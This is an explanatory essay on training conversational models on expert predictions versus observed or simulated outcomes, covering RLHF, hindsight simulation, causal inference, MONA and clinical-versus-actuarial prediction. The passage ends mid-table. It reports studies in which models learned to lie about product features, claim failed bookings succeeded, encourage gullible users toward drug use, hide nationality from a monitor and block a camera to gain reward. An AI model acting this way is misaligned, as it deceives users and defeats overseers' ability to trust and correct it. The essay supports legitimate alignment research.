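# Training AI on Expert Predictions or on Observed Outcomes of Its Conversations

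## The four signals a conversational model can be trained on

A conversational AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to continue text and then learns how to answer people. In the second stage, its developers score its replies, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more common. To score a reply, developers can ask an expert, such as a counselor, to predict whether it will do the user good, or they can measure how users are doing a few weeks later. Neither method is automatically better, because experts can be wrong about how a conversation will affect someone, and a measurement weeks later can reflect many things besides the conversation.

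The choice matters when users ask what to do about a job, an illness or a marriage, but hardly matters when they want a spreadsheet formula. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counted about 38,000 requests for personal guidance among roughly 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, or 6%. About one in eight of those requests concerned a relationship.

### How a score changes a model

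After its first stage of training, a model only continues text. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), one large model at this stage completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then goes on to produce scraps of web page. A model with further training answers in two sentences and stops. In that further training, developers first show the model example conversations, from which it learns the question-and-answer format. Its answers are then scored.

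In the standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes two or more replies to the same prompt and a person marks the better one. People cannot do this for every reply that training will produce. So developers use the collected choices to train a second model, the reward model, which outputs a single number for any reply. The usual link between numbers and choices is a formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model. If replies A and B have the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

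$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead means about a 73% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the chat model writes several replies to a new prompt, the reward model scores each one, and an update makes the higher-scoring replies more probable and the lower-scoring ones less so. This repeats many times without a person reading the replies. If the reward model gives flattering replies undeservedly high scores, the chat model will learn to flatter. For this reason, Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy" and warns that training can over-optimize it.

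Companies combine several scores when they train a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules, and whether users like them. The weights on these scores shape the model's final behavior. A program can often check an answer in mathematics or code, but no program can check advice about a sister. Lambert's textbook has a section on "outcome reward models", but the term there refers to scoring solutions to problems, not to how a user's life goes.

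### One debt, four scores

Suppose a user lent his sister $2,000 a year ago, she has repaid none of it, and he asks whether to confront her. The model could send either of two replies. Reply A agrees that she has behaved badly and drafts a firm message for him to send tonight. Reply B asks what they agreed at the time, mentions that she may remember it differently, and suggests a phone call with an offer of monthly payments. The user gets reply A and sends the message. The developer could now receive four different scores. The numbers in this example are invented.

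| Signal | When it arrives | Score for reply A | What it rests on | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | Minute ten | Thumbs-up | The user's knowledge of his sister and of himself | Everything after minute ten |
| Expert-predicted consequence | The next day | 2 out of 7 | The transcript, and a counselor's experience of family quarrels | The sister's side, and what the user did next |
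| Simulated outcome | Whenever the developer runs it | Peace in 40 of 100 runs, against 65 for reply B | A model's guess at how both siblings behave | Whatever that guess gets wrong |
| Observed outcome | Three weeks later | 6 out of 7 | The user's report of how things stand | What would have followed reply B |

The user who presses thumbs-up knows things nobody else in this example does, such as how his sister took the last argument and how much the money matters to him. But his rating is partly a forecast. He likes the advice because he expects the message to work, and reply A has just made him more confident that it will.

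Experiments suggest that people can approve of an AI's replies even when the conversation makes them less willing to repair a conflict. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real past conflict with an AI over eight rounds. They randomly assigned each participant to an AI that endorsed the user's actions or one that did not. People with the endorsing AI rated its replies 9% higher in quality, but they also became about 25% surer of being in the right and 10% less willing to repair the conflict. The journal version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), covers three experiments with 2,405 participants and again reports less willingness to make repairs. However, participants reported their willingness on a questionnaire, and nobody checked whether they later apologized.

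Real ratings show a similar pattern, with one exception. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated with a thumb up or down. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions drew more approval than average. Approval fell well below average when the transcript had signs that the user had already acted against his or her own values. Users in these transcripts often expressed regret, some of them after sending AI-drafted messages to relatives. Yet users who had come to believe something false still approved at above-average rates. A rating seems to reflect a bad consequence only if it happens before the user rates the conversation and the user recognizes it as bad.

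The counselor in the example gains nothing from hearing that the sister is wrong, and she may have seen how late-night messages affect families. But she reads only one sibling's account, and the transcript ends before the message is sent. Anthropic reports the same limitation in its own research on transcripts, which do not show how people acted on the guidance or what they would have done without it.

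Her 2 out of 7 is also ambiguous, since it could be a forecast of the quarrel or a mark for bad practice. Some developers already use marks for practice as rewards. *TherapyGym* (2026) trains a therapy chatbot, with an AI model playing the patient, on a weighted average of safety scores and the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which gives therapists points for practices such as setting an agenda and assigning homework. For its relationship training, Anthropic had Claude write two replies to each invented scenario and had a separate copy of Claude grade them against the company's written principles. This automatic grading is cheap enough to cover every reply in training, but it reflects how conversations affect users' lives only to the extent that good practice leads to good results.

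A simulator can run the same evening twice, once with each reply, which is impossible with a real family. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the consequences of a reply so that feedback can come after them without real people having to bear them. The simulated sister is still a guess, and if the user didn't mention that the sister lost her job in March, the simulation will leave that out too.

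The survey later shows that the sister had forgotten the loan, has repaid it, and is on good terms with her brother. This may mean the counselor was wrong. But perhaps the sister got a tax refund that week and would have repaid him whatever he sent, even if he sent nothing. Perhaps reply B would also have gotten the loan repaid, and spared her a humiliation that her brother never noticed. The survey records what happened after reply A, but not how much of it reply A caused.

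### How a person fares, and what a reply changes

Predicting how the user will be doing in three weeks is easy to confuse with predicting how much better or worse he will be doing because he got reply A instead of reply B. Training needs the effect of the reply, because the reply is the only thing training can change.

Statisticians write the distinction down with potential outcomes. Let $Y(A)$ be the user's state in three weeks if he gets reply A, and $Y(B)$ his state if he gets reply B. The effect of choosing A over B is $Y(A) - Y(B)$. He gets only one of the replies, so nobody ever observes both terms. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, use the field's name for this, the "fundamental problem of causal inference". What data can give, under the right conditions, is an average over people who resemble each other in whatever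 was known beforehand, $X$:

$$E[\,Y(A) - Y(B) \mid X\,]$$

An ordinary outcome forecast estimates a different quantity, $E[\,Y \mid X\,]$. Suppose one user has a close and forgiving family and will score 8 out of 10 in three weeks after either reply A or reply B. Another is deep in a feud and will score 3 after reply A and 5 after reply B. A forecaster who can tell close families from feuding ones will predict both scores fairly well without learning anything about which reply to send.

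Training on these records can make the model worse. Suppose the model happened to send reply A to the user with the close family and reply B to the user with the feuding one. The records then contain an 8 after A and a 5 after B, and a developer who trains on them will teach the model to prefer A, even though A helps neither user and lowers one user's outcome by two points. This is called confounding, because the difference in outcomes came from who received which reply.

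A field experiment on student aid shows the same gap between forecasts and effects outside AI: a sound forecast of who would fail to file was a poor guide to whom a reminder would help. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyzed reminders to more than 53,000 college students to renew their financial-aid applications. In one year the reminders raised early filing by 6.4 percentage points, from a baseline of 37%. The paper also examined whom a college should remind if it can remind only some students, and found that choosing those predicted least likely to file was detrimental. Students in the middle of the range were better targets, and the paper's preferred rule achieved about 75% of the benefit by reminding half of the students.

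Medicine has had the same problem with risk scores. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) argues that the useful question for a treatment decision is what a patient's risk would be if they started or stopped the treatment. *From algorithms to action* (2022) adds that larger datasets and more flexible algorithms do not close the gap between accurate prediction and useful decisions, because the gap is causal. A chatbot company therefore can't close it just by collecting more follow-up surveys. If the surveys are confounded as in the two-family example, even a million of them would give a precise but wrong estimate.

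The cleanest remedy is to assign replies at random. If a coin flip decides which reply a user gets, the two groups differ on average only in the reply, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the average effect of getting one reply rather than the other. Without random assignment, an analyst has to assume that the recorded facts about users include everything that influenced both the reply and the outcome. Every kind of user must also have some chance of getting each reply. If the model never sends reply A to recently bereaved users, an analyst can't learn its effect on them from the data, however much there is.

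Reinforcement learning compares replies to the same prompt, so any part of a score that depends only on the user is the same for every reply and cancels out. A score could therefore forecast people's lives very accurately and give training no direction, or forecast them poorly and still help training favor better replies. For example, a counselor who cannot predict which of her clients will be content next month may still be right that late-night ultimatums make quarrels worse. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* gives reasons to expect inaccurate forecasts of life outcomes from both humans and algorithms, and advises decision makers to focus less on accuracy and more on whether decisions improve. Evidence that experts forecast people's futures badly counts only indirectly against using their ratings as a reward.

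### What speaks for each source

A counselor can rate reply A before any user sees it, so the model can learn that a message is cruel without anyone losing a sister. This is a very large advantage for advice about suicide or medication. The counselor can also compare replies A and B for the same user, which amounts to judging the effect directly. A survey can never do that for a single person. And she can give reasons, such as "This message shames her in writing," which a developer can check against other cases, dispute, or turn into a rule for replies that no counselor will read.

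One reason to train on outcomes is that they are what everyone involved cares about, and a counselor's rating is useful mainly as a forecast of them. Another is that outcomes can contradict a theory that all the counselors share. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies should offer an optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being. Its examples of such outcomes are less regret, progress toward one's goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. It suggests following up with consenting users days or weeks after a conversation.

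The drawback is that a conversation may contain thirty replies, but the survey yields only a few numbers about all of them together, long after the model wrote them. Anderson and colleagues describe one way around this: training a model to predict a conversation's eventual outcome from its early part, and using those predictions as rewards along the way. Training on outcomes would then still rely on a reward model's predictions, but that model would have learned from records of how earlier users fared, whereas one based on expert ratings learns from what counselors expected to happen.

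## Theory and simulation: what each signal teaches a model to do

The brother's thumbs-up was partly a prediction, and the reply he was rating had changed it. Liang and colleagues base their case for simulated outcomes on this point. They compare two ways of valuing a conversation, which differ only in whose beliefs about the world they use.

Let $z$ be the user's state of mind when the conversation ends, and let $s$ be the state of the world, for instance whether a certain television has the resolution the user wants. $U(s,z)$ is how well things can be expected to go for someone who enters world $s$ in state of mind $z$. The state of mind matters because it determines what the user does next. The foresight value averages over the worlds that the user now believes in, $b(s \mid z)$:

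$$V_{\text{foresight}} = E_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[\,U(s,z)\,]$$

The hindsight value averages over the worlds that a separate world model, $W$, considers likely:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = E_{s \sim W}[\,U(s,z)\,]$$

The reply affects both values through the user's next decision, but it also affects the foresight value through the beliefs $b$. Training can therefore raise the foresight value either by improving the user's decision or by making the user more optimistic about the world. Only a better decision can raise the hindsight value, provided that the conversation is not an input to $W$. If the world model is a language model, a developer can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of its prompt.

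### One television

In Liang and colleagues' experiments, one customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one. Option A costs $1,860 and Option C costs $1,438, and both have 8K. Option B costs $1,010, but the product table, which only the chatbot can see, lists no resolution for it.

The researchers score each choice. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid. If Option B turns out not to have 8K, C scores 1438/1438 = 1, A scores 1438/1860 = 0.77 and B scores −1.

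Suppose that one in three televisions with no listed resolution has 8K (an invented figure). If a chatbot falsely confirms that Option B has 8K, the customer expects a perfect purchase, worth 1, but its real expected value is 1/3 − 2/3 = −0.33. If an honest chatbot admits that B's resolution is unknown, the customer buys C, which is worth 1 if B lacks 8K and 1010/1438 = 0.70 if B has it, or 0.90 on average. The customer also expects 0.90, because his beliefs now match the facts.

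| Reply | Purchase | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that B has 8K | B | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| Admits that B's resolution is unknown | C | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Training on the foresight value favors the lie by 0.10, and training on the hindsight value favors the honest reply by 1.23. In the transcripts Liang and colleagues print, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback did tell the customer that B had 8K, and he bought B. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

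### Higher ratings, worse purchases

Liang and colleagues ran the comparison on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Each conversation offered three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbots were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated what happened after the purchase. It consulted the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy, and picked the store it preferred. Depending on the condition, it picked the store either right after the conversations or after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. The researchers collected 11,000 of these preferences for each task, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, and kept another 1,200 cases for testing.

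With immediate feedback, the simulated customers' ratings rose throughout training while the true utility of their purchases fell. Llama-2-7B ended the shopping task with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average utility of −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1 and only unsuitable ones score below 0, at least 71% of customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. When trained with hindsight feedback, the model had an average rating of 0.41 and an average utility of 0.18. The restaurant and course tasks showed the same pattern.

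This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a formal version by Skalse and colleagues, in which a score is hackable if it can rank two ways of behaving in the opposite order from the true goal. The foresight value does this with the two replies about the television. The law also suggests that harder optimization should widen the gap between the measure and the goal, and here it did. The figures above come from the standard recipe with a reward model. A milder method, which learns from the fixed set of preferences and never scores new replies, gave a similar rating (0.95) but a higher utility (−0.51).

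Averaging several reward models is a common defense against reward hacking. *Multi-Reward Hacking* notes that averaging reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the models share systematic errors. A panel of counselors would have the same weakness if they all overrated the same kind of reply.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online for short shopping tasks. Half consulted a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again and chose whether to keep the item.

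| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings did not distinguish between the two chatbots. The effect also seems to extend beyond shopping, the only subject of this training. On a benchmark for made-up facts, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before the training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

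However, these results count mainly against raters who lack the facts. A rater in the customer's position cannot catch the lie about Option B, but a salesperson with the product table could catch it before any purchase. The experiments had no such rater. Liang and colleagues do say that their argument covers a separate evaluator, whose beliefs also come partly from the conversation. The counselor in the debt example falls between these two cases, because the conversation cannot alter her experience of other families, but she has no independent source of facts about the sister.

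### What the simulator has to get right

Hindsight simulation replaces the user's beliefs with a simulator's, and simulators make mistakes too. Liang and colleagues argue that these mistakes do limited harm as long as they are independent of the reply, because the chatbot then gains nothing by distorting anyone's beliefs. They tested a worse simulator by using Llama-2-7B, the same small model as the chatbot, to simulate the outcomes. True utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above −0.71.

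This is an easy test, since a simulator of shopping mostly has to check whether a product has a feature. A simulator of family life has to predict what people will do, and there the independence argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose the simulated sister forgives late-night messages in 80% of runs, while real sisters forgive them 40% of the time. No reply can change this error, but replies that get the user to send such a message will score well, so training will reinforce them. Independence removes the reward for deceiving the user about the outcome, but the model is still rewarded for steering him toward actions whose results the simulator overestimates.

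The separation is also incomplete in practice. The evaluator sees the conversation as well as the simulated outcome, so a charming reply can still get a slightly higher score.

Another weakness is that hindsight covers only the facts that the simulation reveals. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers were known to have them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and found that the racks were adjustable, so they had no reason to complain. The utility rule scores the purchase at 770/950 = 0.81 rather than 1, but the customer never learns about the cheaper dishwasher. A follow-up survey also misses facts that customers never learn.

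Hindsight also covers only a limited number of steps. Liang and colleagues prove that a verdict after $N$ steps comes close to one made with the whole future in view, but the proof relies on discounting, which makes each later step count for less. If each step counts 10% less than the one before, then after 10 steps the unseen future could still account for up to 31% of the largest possible difference between two replies. After 50 steps, it could account for less than 1%. One step is nearly enough to judge advice about a television, but advice about a marriage may have its main effects years later, and few people would discount those to almost nothing.

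The simulated customer must also behave like a real one. Liang and colleagues checked this in ten scenarios with 30 people each. The simulated customer preferred the same store as the human majority in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. That is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, a simulator that agreed with the majority just 80% of the time would still match all ten about one time in nine.

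### When training changes the person who answers

Instead of using forecasts or simulators, a developer could reward the model based on what users report weeks later. The model could then score well by helping users, or by changing what they want and what they report.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how training can lead a model to the second route. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds.

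In the setting closest to outcome-based training, simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying cigarettes. Each user asked for advice, made a decision, and then continued the conversation and rated it. Users who went ahead had a good time and gave higher ratings afterward, which the researchers call unrealistic. The model learned to get better ratings by leaving out the risks, which led many more users to go ahead.

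In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the model began avoiding complaints by talking users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

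The harm can also be concentrated on a few people. In therapy-style conversations, Williams and colleagues made 2% of the users gullible and had them reward the model for encouraging things like drug use. The model learned to encourage those users and to answer everyone else properly. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. The harm might also be hard to see in average outcomes. If the advice lowered each of these users' well-being by three points on a ten-point scale, the average over all users would fall by only 0.06 points.

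This 2024 experiment used small models and no real users, and the ratings came within one or two turns. In conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm did not clearly increase. The study is therefore direct evidence about immediate ratings, and applies to later surveys only by analogy. The analogy has some force because in both cases the person giving the score has talked with the model. OpenAI saw a milder form of the problem in a real product in 2025, when it rolled back a flattering update to GPT-4o.

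A harder case is the user who sincerely approves of how the conversation changed him. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask whose judgment should count then. In their example, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he would initially score at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who scores each further round at +100. If the system's reward is Bob's opinion at each moment, two rounds total 0 and three total +100, so a system that plans at least three rounds ahead will convert him. If Bob judges everything at the end, one round is enough, because by then he approves of that round too.

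A survey three weeks after a conversation resembles the second case, because the conversation has already influenced the person answering. The developer could instead ask users for their goals beforehand and measure progress toward those. Carroll and colleagues also have an example against this approach, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, the greatest ambition of a character named Derek is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he dislikes the life once he has it.

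Changing the date of the survey doesn't solve the problem either. Clickbait raises engagement today and reduces trust later, so measuring over a longer period exposes it. But a longer period also gives slow persuasion more time to work. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for whose judgment should count, and find that each one either permits influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious rule allows the AI to act only if every version of the user would prefer the result to having no AI. In Bob's case, the AI would have to do nothing. The rule would also exclude a good deal of therapy and teaching, which people seek out in order to change.

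Outcomes that don't depend on the user's opinion are harder to shift in this way. Bank records will show whether the sister has repaid the $2,000, however her brother now feels about it. But training on repayment alone would reward advice to make threats if threats get loans repaid.

### Rewarding only what an overseer foresees

Suppose the brother has five conversations with the model before the survey. In the first, the model could lower his hopes of getting the money back, so that a small repayment later feels like a success. Ordinary reinforcement learning can credit all five conversations for a good survey result, so the model can learn this strategy even if no developer has thought of it.

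Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to cut this link. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, and the method is the strongest theoretical case for training on expert predictions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favors the step $i$ that maximizes

$$r_i + E[\,\gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \cdots\,]$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for the step itself, the later terms are the rewards that follow it, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. MONA replaces everything in the brackets with one number, $A_i$. This is an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be, and the overseer makes it without seeing what actually followed:

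$$r_i + A_i$$

In the example, the counselor scores the first conversation by what she expects it to do for the brother. If she sees no benefit in lowering his hopes, the strategy earns no reward, even if she doesn't notice the manipulation, because the survey result is never used in training on the first conversation. Her task is much easier than detecting every harmful plan. The model can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways whose value the counselor can see.

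Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. The tests were rewarded for being correct, but not for being thorough. Ordinary training produced tests so simple that bad code could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

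The second setting involved loan applications. With a monitor overseeing this step, a model first rewrote each application as a summary that left out the applicant's nationality. It then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the "correct" decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For example, when an applicant who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113 was a Welsh woman, the summary described a very low debt-to-income ratio, but when she was an otherwise identical English woman, it described very little disposable income. The monitor almost never flagged a summary. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and its decisions did not change when the researchers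 switched the nationalities.

The third was a small grid world in which an agent pushes a block into a hole, and a camera ends the round when it detects the block going in. An agent that planned far ahead learned to obstruct the camera and push in a second block for extra reward, but the MONA agent did not.

Farquhar and colleagues also added random noise to the overseer's forecasts in the grid world, and the agent did the task less reliably. But even with a lot of noise, they could find a planning horizon, sometimes longer than MONA's single step, at which the agent performed well and left the camera alone. So noisy forecasts can still be useful, though random noise is a milder kind of error than a mistaken belief that every counselor shares.

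In practice, a reward model would have to stand in for the counselor. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) came closer to that situation by replacing the grid world's exact approval with learned classifiers, and found a tradeoff between safety and capability.

### What happens when outcomes return

In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues found that the cheating came back when they based the overseer's approval on a simulation of what follows each step. A fixed copy of the decision-making model read each summary and made a decision, and the result served as the summary's approval score. The model learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the fixed copy. They present this as a concrete way that hindsight feedback, such as Liang and colleagues', can fail.

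The loan result supports the worry that training will exploit a simulated decision-maker. It is less clear as evidence about inaccurate simulators, because the fault was in the goal. The records did reward the use of nationality, and the simulation reproduced this correctly. A follow-up measure of users' lives could have a similar fault if it rewarded something nobody would defend on reflection, such as contentment that comes from giving up.

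Farquhar and colleagues also describe a range of options between pure prediction and pure outcomes. At the safe end, the overseer asks whether a step would help if the overseer had to finish the task. Next, the overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the model continues the task. The overseer can also hand the forecast to a prediction market or a research team. Simulations are closer to the outcome end. At the far end, the overseer waits for the real result and scores the step by it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Moving toward outcomes should raise measured reward but also leave more room for strategies that no one understands.

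A counselor could presumably base her scores on published trials of other people and stay near the safe end. If she kept revising her scores according to how this model's own users had fared, their outcomes would again influence the training, only more slowly.

The MONA paper illustrates a drawback of the method with the game of Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of move 37 in the second game, which experts at first took for a blunder. An overseer who scored moves by how promising they looked would have trained the program not to play it. In the same way, a model trained on counselors' forecasts will not learn a kind of reply that helps people for reasons no counselor understands. How much this matters depends on how much good advice remains undiscovered and on how far one trusts the outcome measure, which is perfect in Go.

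MONA also doesn't prevent a single flattering reply. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, adding that a model trained this way still has an incentive to make the rater believe that an action will turn out well, which is the problem Liang and colleagues started with. Hindsight keeps a reply from being rewarded for raising false hopes, while MONA keeps a series of replies from being rewarded for a plan that nobody endorsed. A company that trains a model on long conversations would have to worry about both problems.

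Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when developers could usually still detect and correct cheating. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes the method among its options for more capable systems. It acknowledges that the method lowers performance and that a very powerful system could still exploit the approval used to train it.

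### Training on simulated patients and students

Several groups have trained models for medicine and teaching using simulated people. In *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*, Jang, Tran and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that explains hospital discharge notes. After each practice conversation, a simulated patient took a multiple-choice test on the note, and the chatbot's reward depended on the patient's answers. The reward is thus an early outcome, measured on a simulated patient rather than a real one. During training, the chatbot's explanations became shorter and easier to read, and the simulated patient's scores rose.

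Jang and colleagues then tried the chatbot on students who played patients. Four students who learned from it averaged 0.719 on the test. Five who learned from a non-expert person averaged 0.650, and four who learned from an expert averaged 0.750. These groups are too small to rank the three kinds of teacher. No group used a version without the reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show whether the chatbot's practice on simulated patients helped. They acknowledge that their simulated patient may not behave like real ones.

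*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger check. A Gemini model interviewed simulated patients who revealed important facts only if it built rapport and asked the right questions. The reward was an AI grader's score of each interview against a clinical rubric, not the patients' later health, which makes it closer to a mark for good practice.

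To test the result, 32 psychiatrists played patients in 60 pairs of interviews, each pair made up of one interview with the trained model and one with the original. Other psychiatrists, who did not know which model was which, scored the transcripts and gave the trained model the higher score in 77% of pairs. It averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale of clinical skill, against 2.32 for the original, so training on simulated patients also improved interviews with people. The trained model still had serious gaps. In a separate set of simulated cases designed to provoke mistakes, it failed to send patients to urgent care when they needed it in 12.9% of cases, down from 30.5%.

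Schmidgall and colleagues also ran the same 60 cases with simulated patients instead of the psychiatrists, which shows how far the simulator can be trusted. Training raised the model's score from the AI grader by 0.34 when the patients were simulated, but by only 0.21 when psychiatrists played them. The trained model also took a median of only 16 turns per interview with simulated patients, compared with 60 with psychiatrists.

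The match was worse for individual cases. The correlation between a case's gain in simulation and its gain with a psychiatrist was 0.14, and the margin of error included zero. Some of this mismatch is noise, since each gain comes from a handful of conversations. Still, the simulator got the direction of the average effect right but gave little guidance about which patients the training helped. A developer could use such a simulator to choose between two versions of a model, but using it to decide which reply suits which user would be much riskier.

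Simulated students can fail more completely. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested language models playing students with a particular misconception. The simulated students received feedback about their own misconception, feedback about a different one on a similar topic, or feedback with no useful content. Feedback about their own misconception changed their behavior little more than the other two kinds did. After almost any feedback, they dropped the false belief and solved the problem again. Models that were better at solving problems were worse at playing students, so more capable models will not necessarily make better simulators. A tutor trained on such students would earn about the same reward for a good explanation as for an irrelevant one, so it would not learn to prefer the good one.

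*TellOnce* (2026) compared simulated users with records of real people overseeing AI coding agents, using 790 moments from the work of five AI researchers. The person corrected the agent in 357 of these moments and let it continue in the rest. The simulated user identified the preference behind a real correction about two-thirds of the time. These are short-term preferences about code, which are probably easier to guess than how someone will feel about a sister.

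*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to improve the simulator. An AI model writes a description of a user from a real conversation, and other models act out the conversation from that description. A judge lists where the simulated user departs from the real one, and the first model revises its description. This can make a simulated brother argue more like the real one. But the comparison uses only the conversation, so it doesn't test what the simulated brother does after he closes the chat or how his sister replies.

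## Experts against statistical rules: the studies of clinical and actuarial prediction

Researchers have rarely checked simulators against what real people did later, but they have checked human experts this way since the 1920s. They have asked psychiatrists, counselors and admissions officers to predict how individual people would fare, and compared the predictions with those of simple formulas. In clinical prediction, a person combines the information in their head, while actuarial prediction uses a fixed formula, sometimes just a count of points. The formulas have usually done at least as well as the experts. That record is a serious argument against rewarding a model based on what a counselor expects, although it applies more narrowly than it first seems to.

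### The terms of a fair comparison

The American psychologist Paul Meehl set out how to compare clinicians with statistical formulas in a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Both must make predictions about the same people from the same information, and a researcher must then compare the predictions with what happened. In a 1989 article in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl added that researchers must test the formula on new cases, because testing it on the cases used to build it overstates its accuracy.

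Meehl also distinguished the kind of information used in a prediction from the way it is combined. Once a psychiatrist has recorded an impression as a number, a formula can use it. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1941 study in which Wittman used a 30-item scale to predict the outcome of electroshock therapy. Many of the items were psychiatric impressions, such as whether a patient had an "oral" or an "anal" character. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for about 81% of 343 patients, against about 45% for the psychiatric staff. Since the scale relied on the kind of impressions that psychiatrists already form, its advantage probably came from how it combined them.

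In a 1943 study, counselors predicted the grades of college freshmen from aptitude scores, high school records, personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about each student's home and hobbies, and an interview. An equation that used only the aptitude score and the high school record predicted women's grades as well as the counselors did. It predicted men's grades better, explaining 8 percentage points more of the variation.

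In the oldest comparison, published in 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted whether Illinois prisoners would violate parole by counting how many of 21 favorable factors each man had. Two prison psychiatrists also made predictions. The comparison was less even because the psychiatrists could leave a man undecided, while the count covered everyone. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that 30% of the men one psychiatrist expected to violate parole did so, compared with 51% for the other psychiatrist and 51% for the count.

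About 20 such comparisons existed by 1954, and a later recount found that clinicians had won none of them. Meehl's book ends with the words "always the actuary will have the final word," but he allowed that clinicians might notice things. He argued that whatever they notice, they end up making a prediction, and anyone can count how often such predictions come true. If a counselor says that a case is special, the question is how often she is right when she says so.

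### The Goldberg rule

The best-known formula in this literature takes one line of arithmetic. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, compared it with 29 clinical psychologists. They had to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones (an older term for people with anxiety and similar troubles) using only scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Meehl had picked this task because clinicians believed that the answer lay in the pattern of the whole profile, so that adding up scores should work badly. The rule adds three scales and subtracts two:

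$$\text{index} = L + Pa + Sc - Hy - Pt$$

The scales measure paranoia (*Pa*), schizophrenia (*Sc*), hysteria (*Hy*), obsessive worry (*Pt*) and attempts to look good (*L*). Dawes, Faust and Meehl give the cutoff as 45, and patients with a higher index are labeled psychotic. A hypothetical patient who scores 50, 70, 75, 60 and 65, in the order of the formula, has an index of 70 and is labeled psychotic. Another who scores 50, 60, 65, 80 and 85 has an index of 10 and is labeled neurotic.

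Goldberg had profiles from 861 patients at seven hospitals and clinics. The table shows how strongly each set of predictions correlated with the patients' diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
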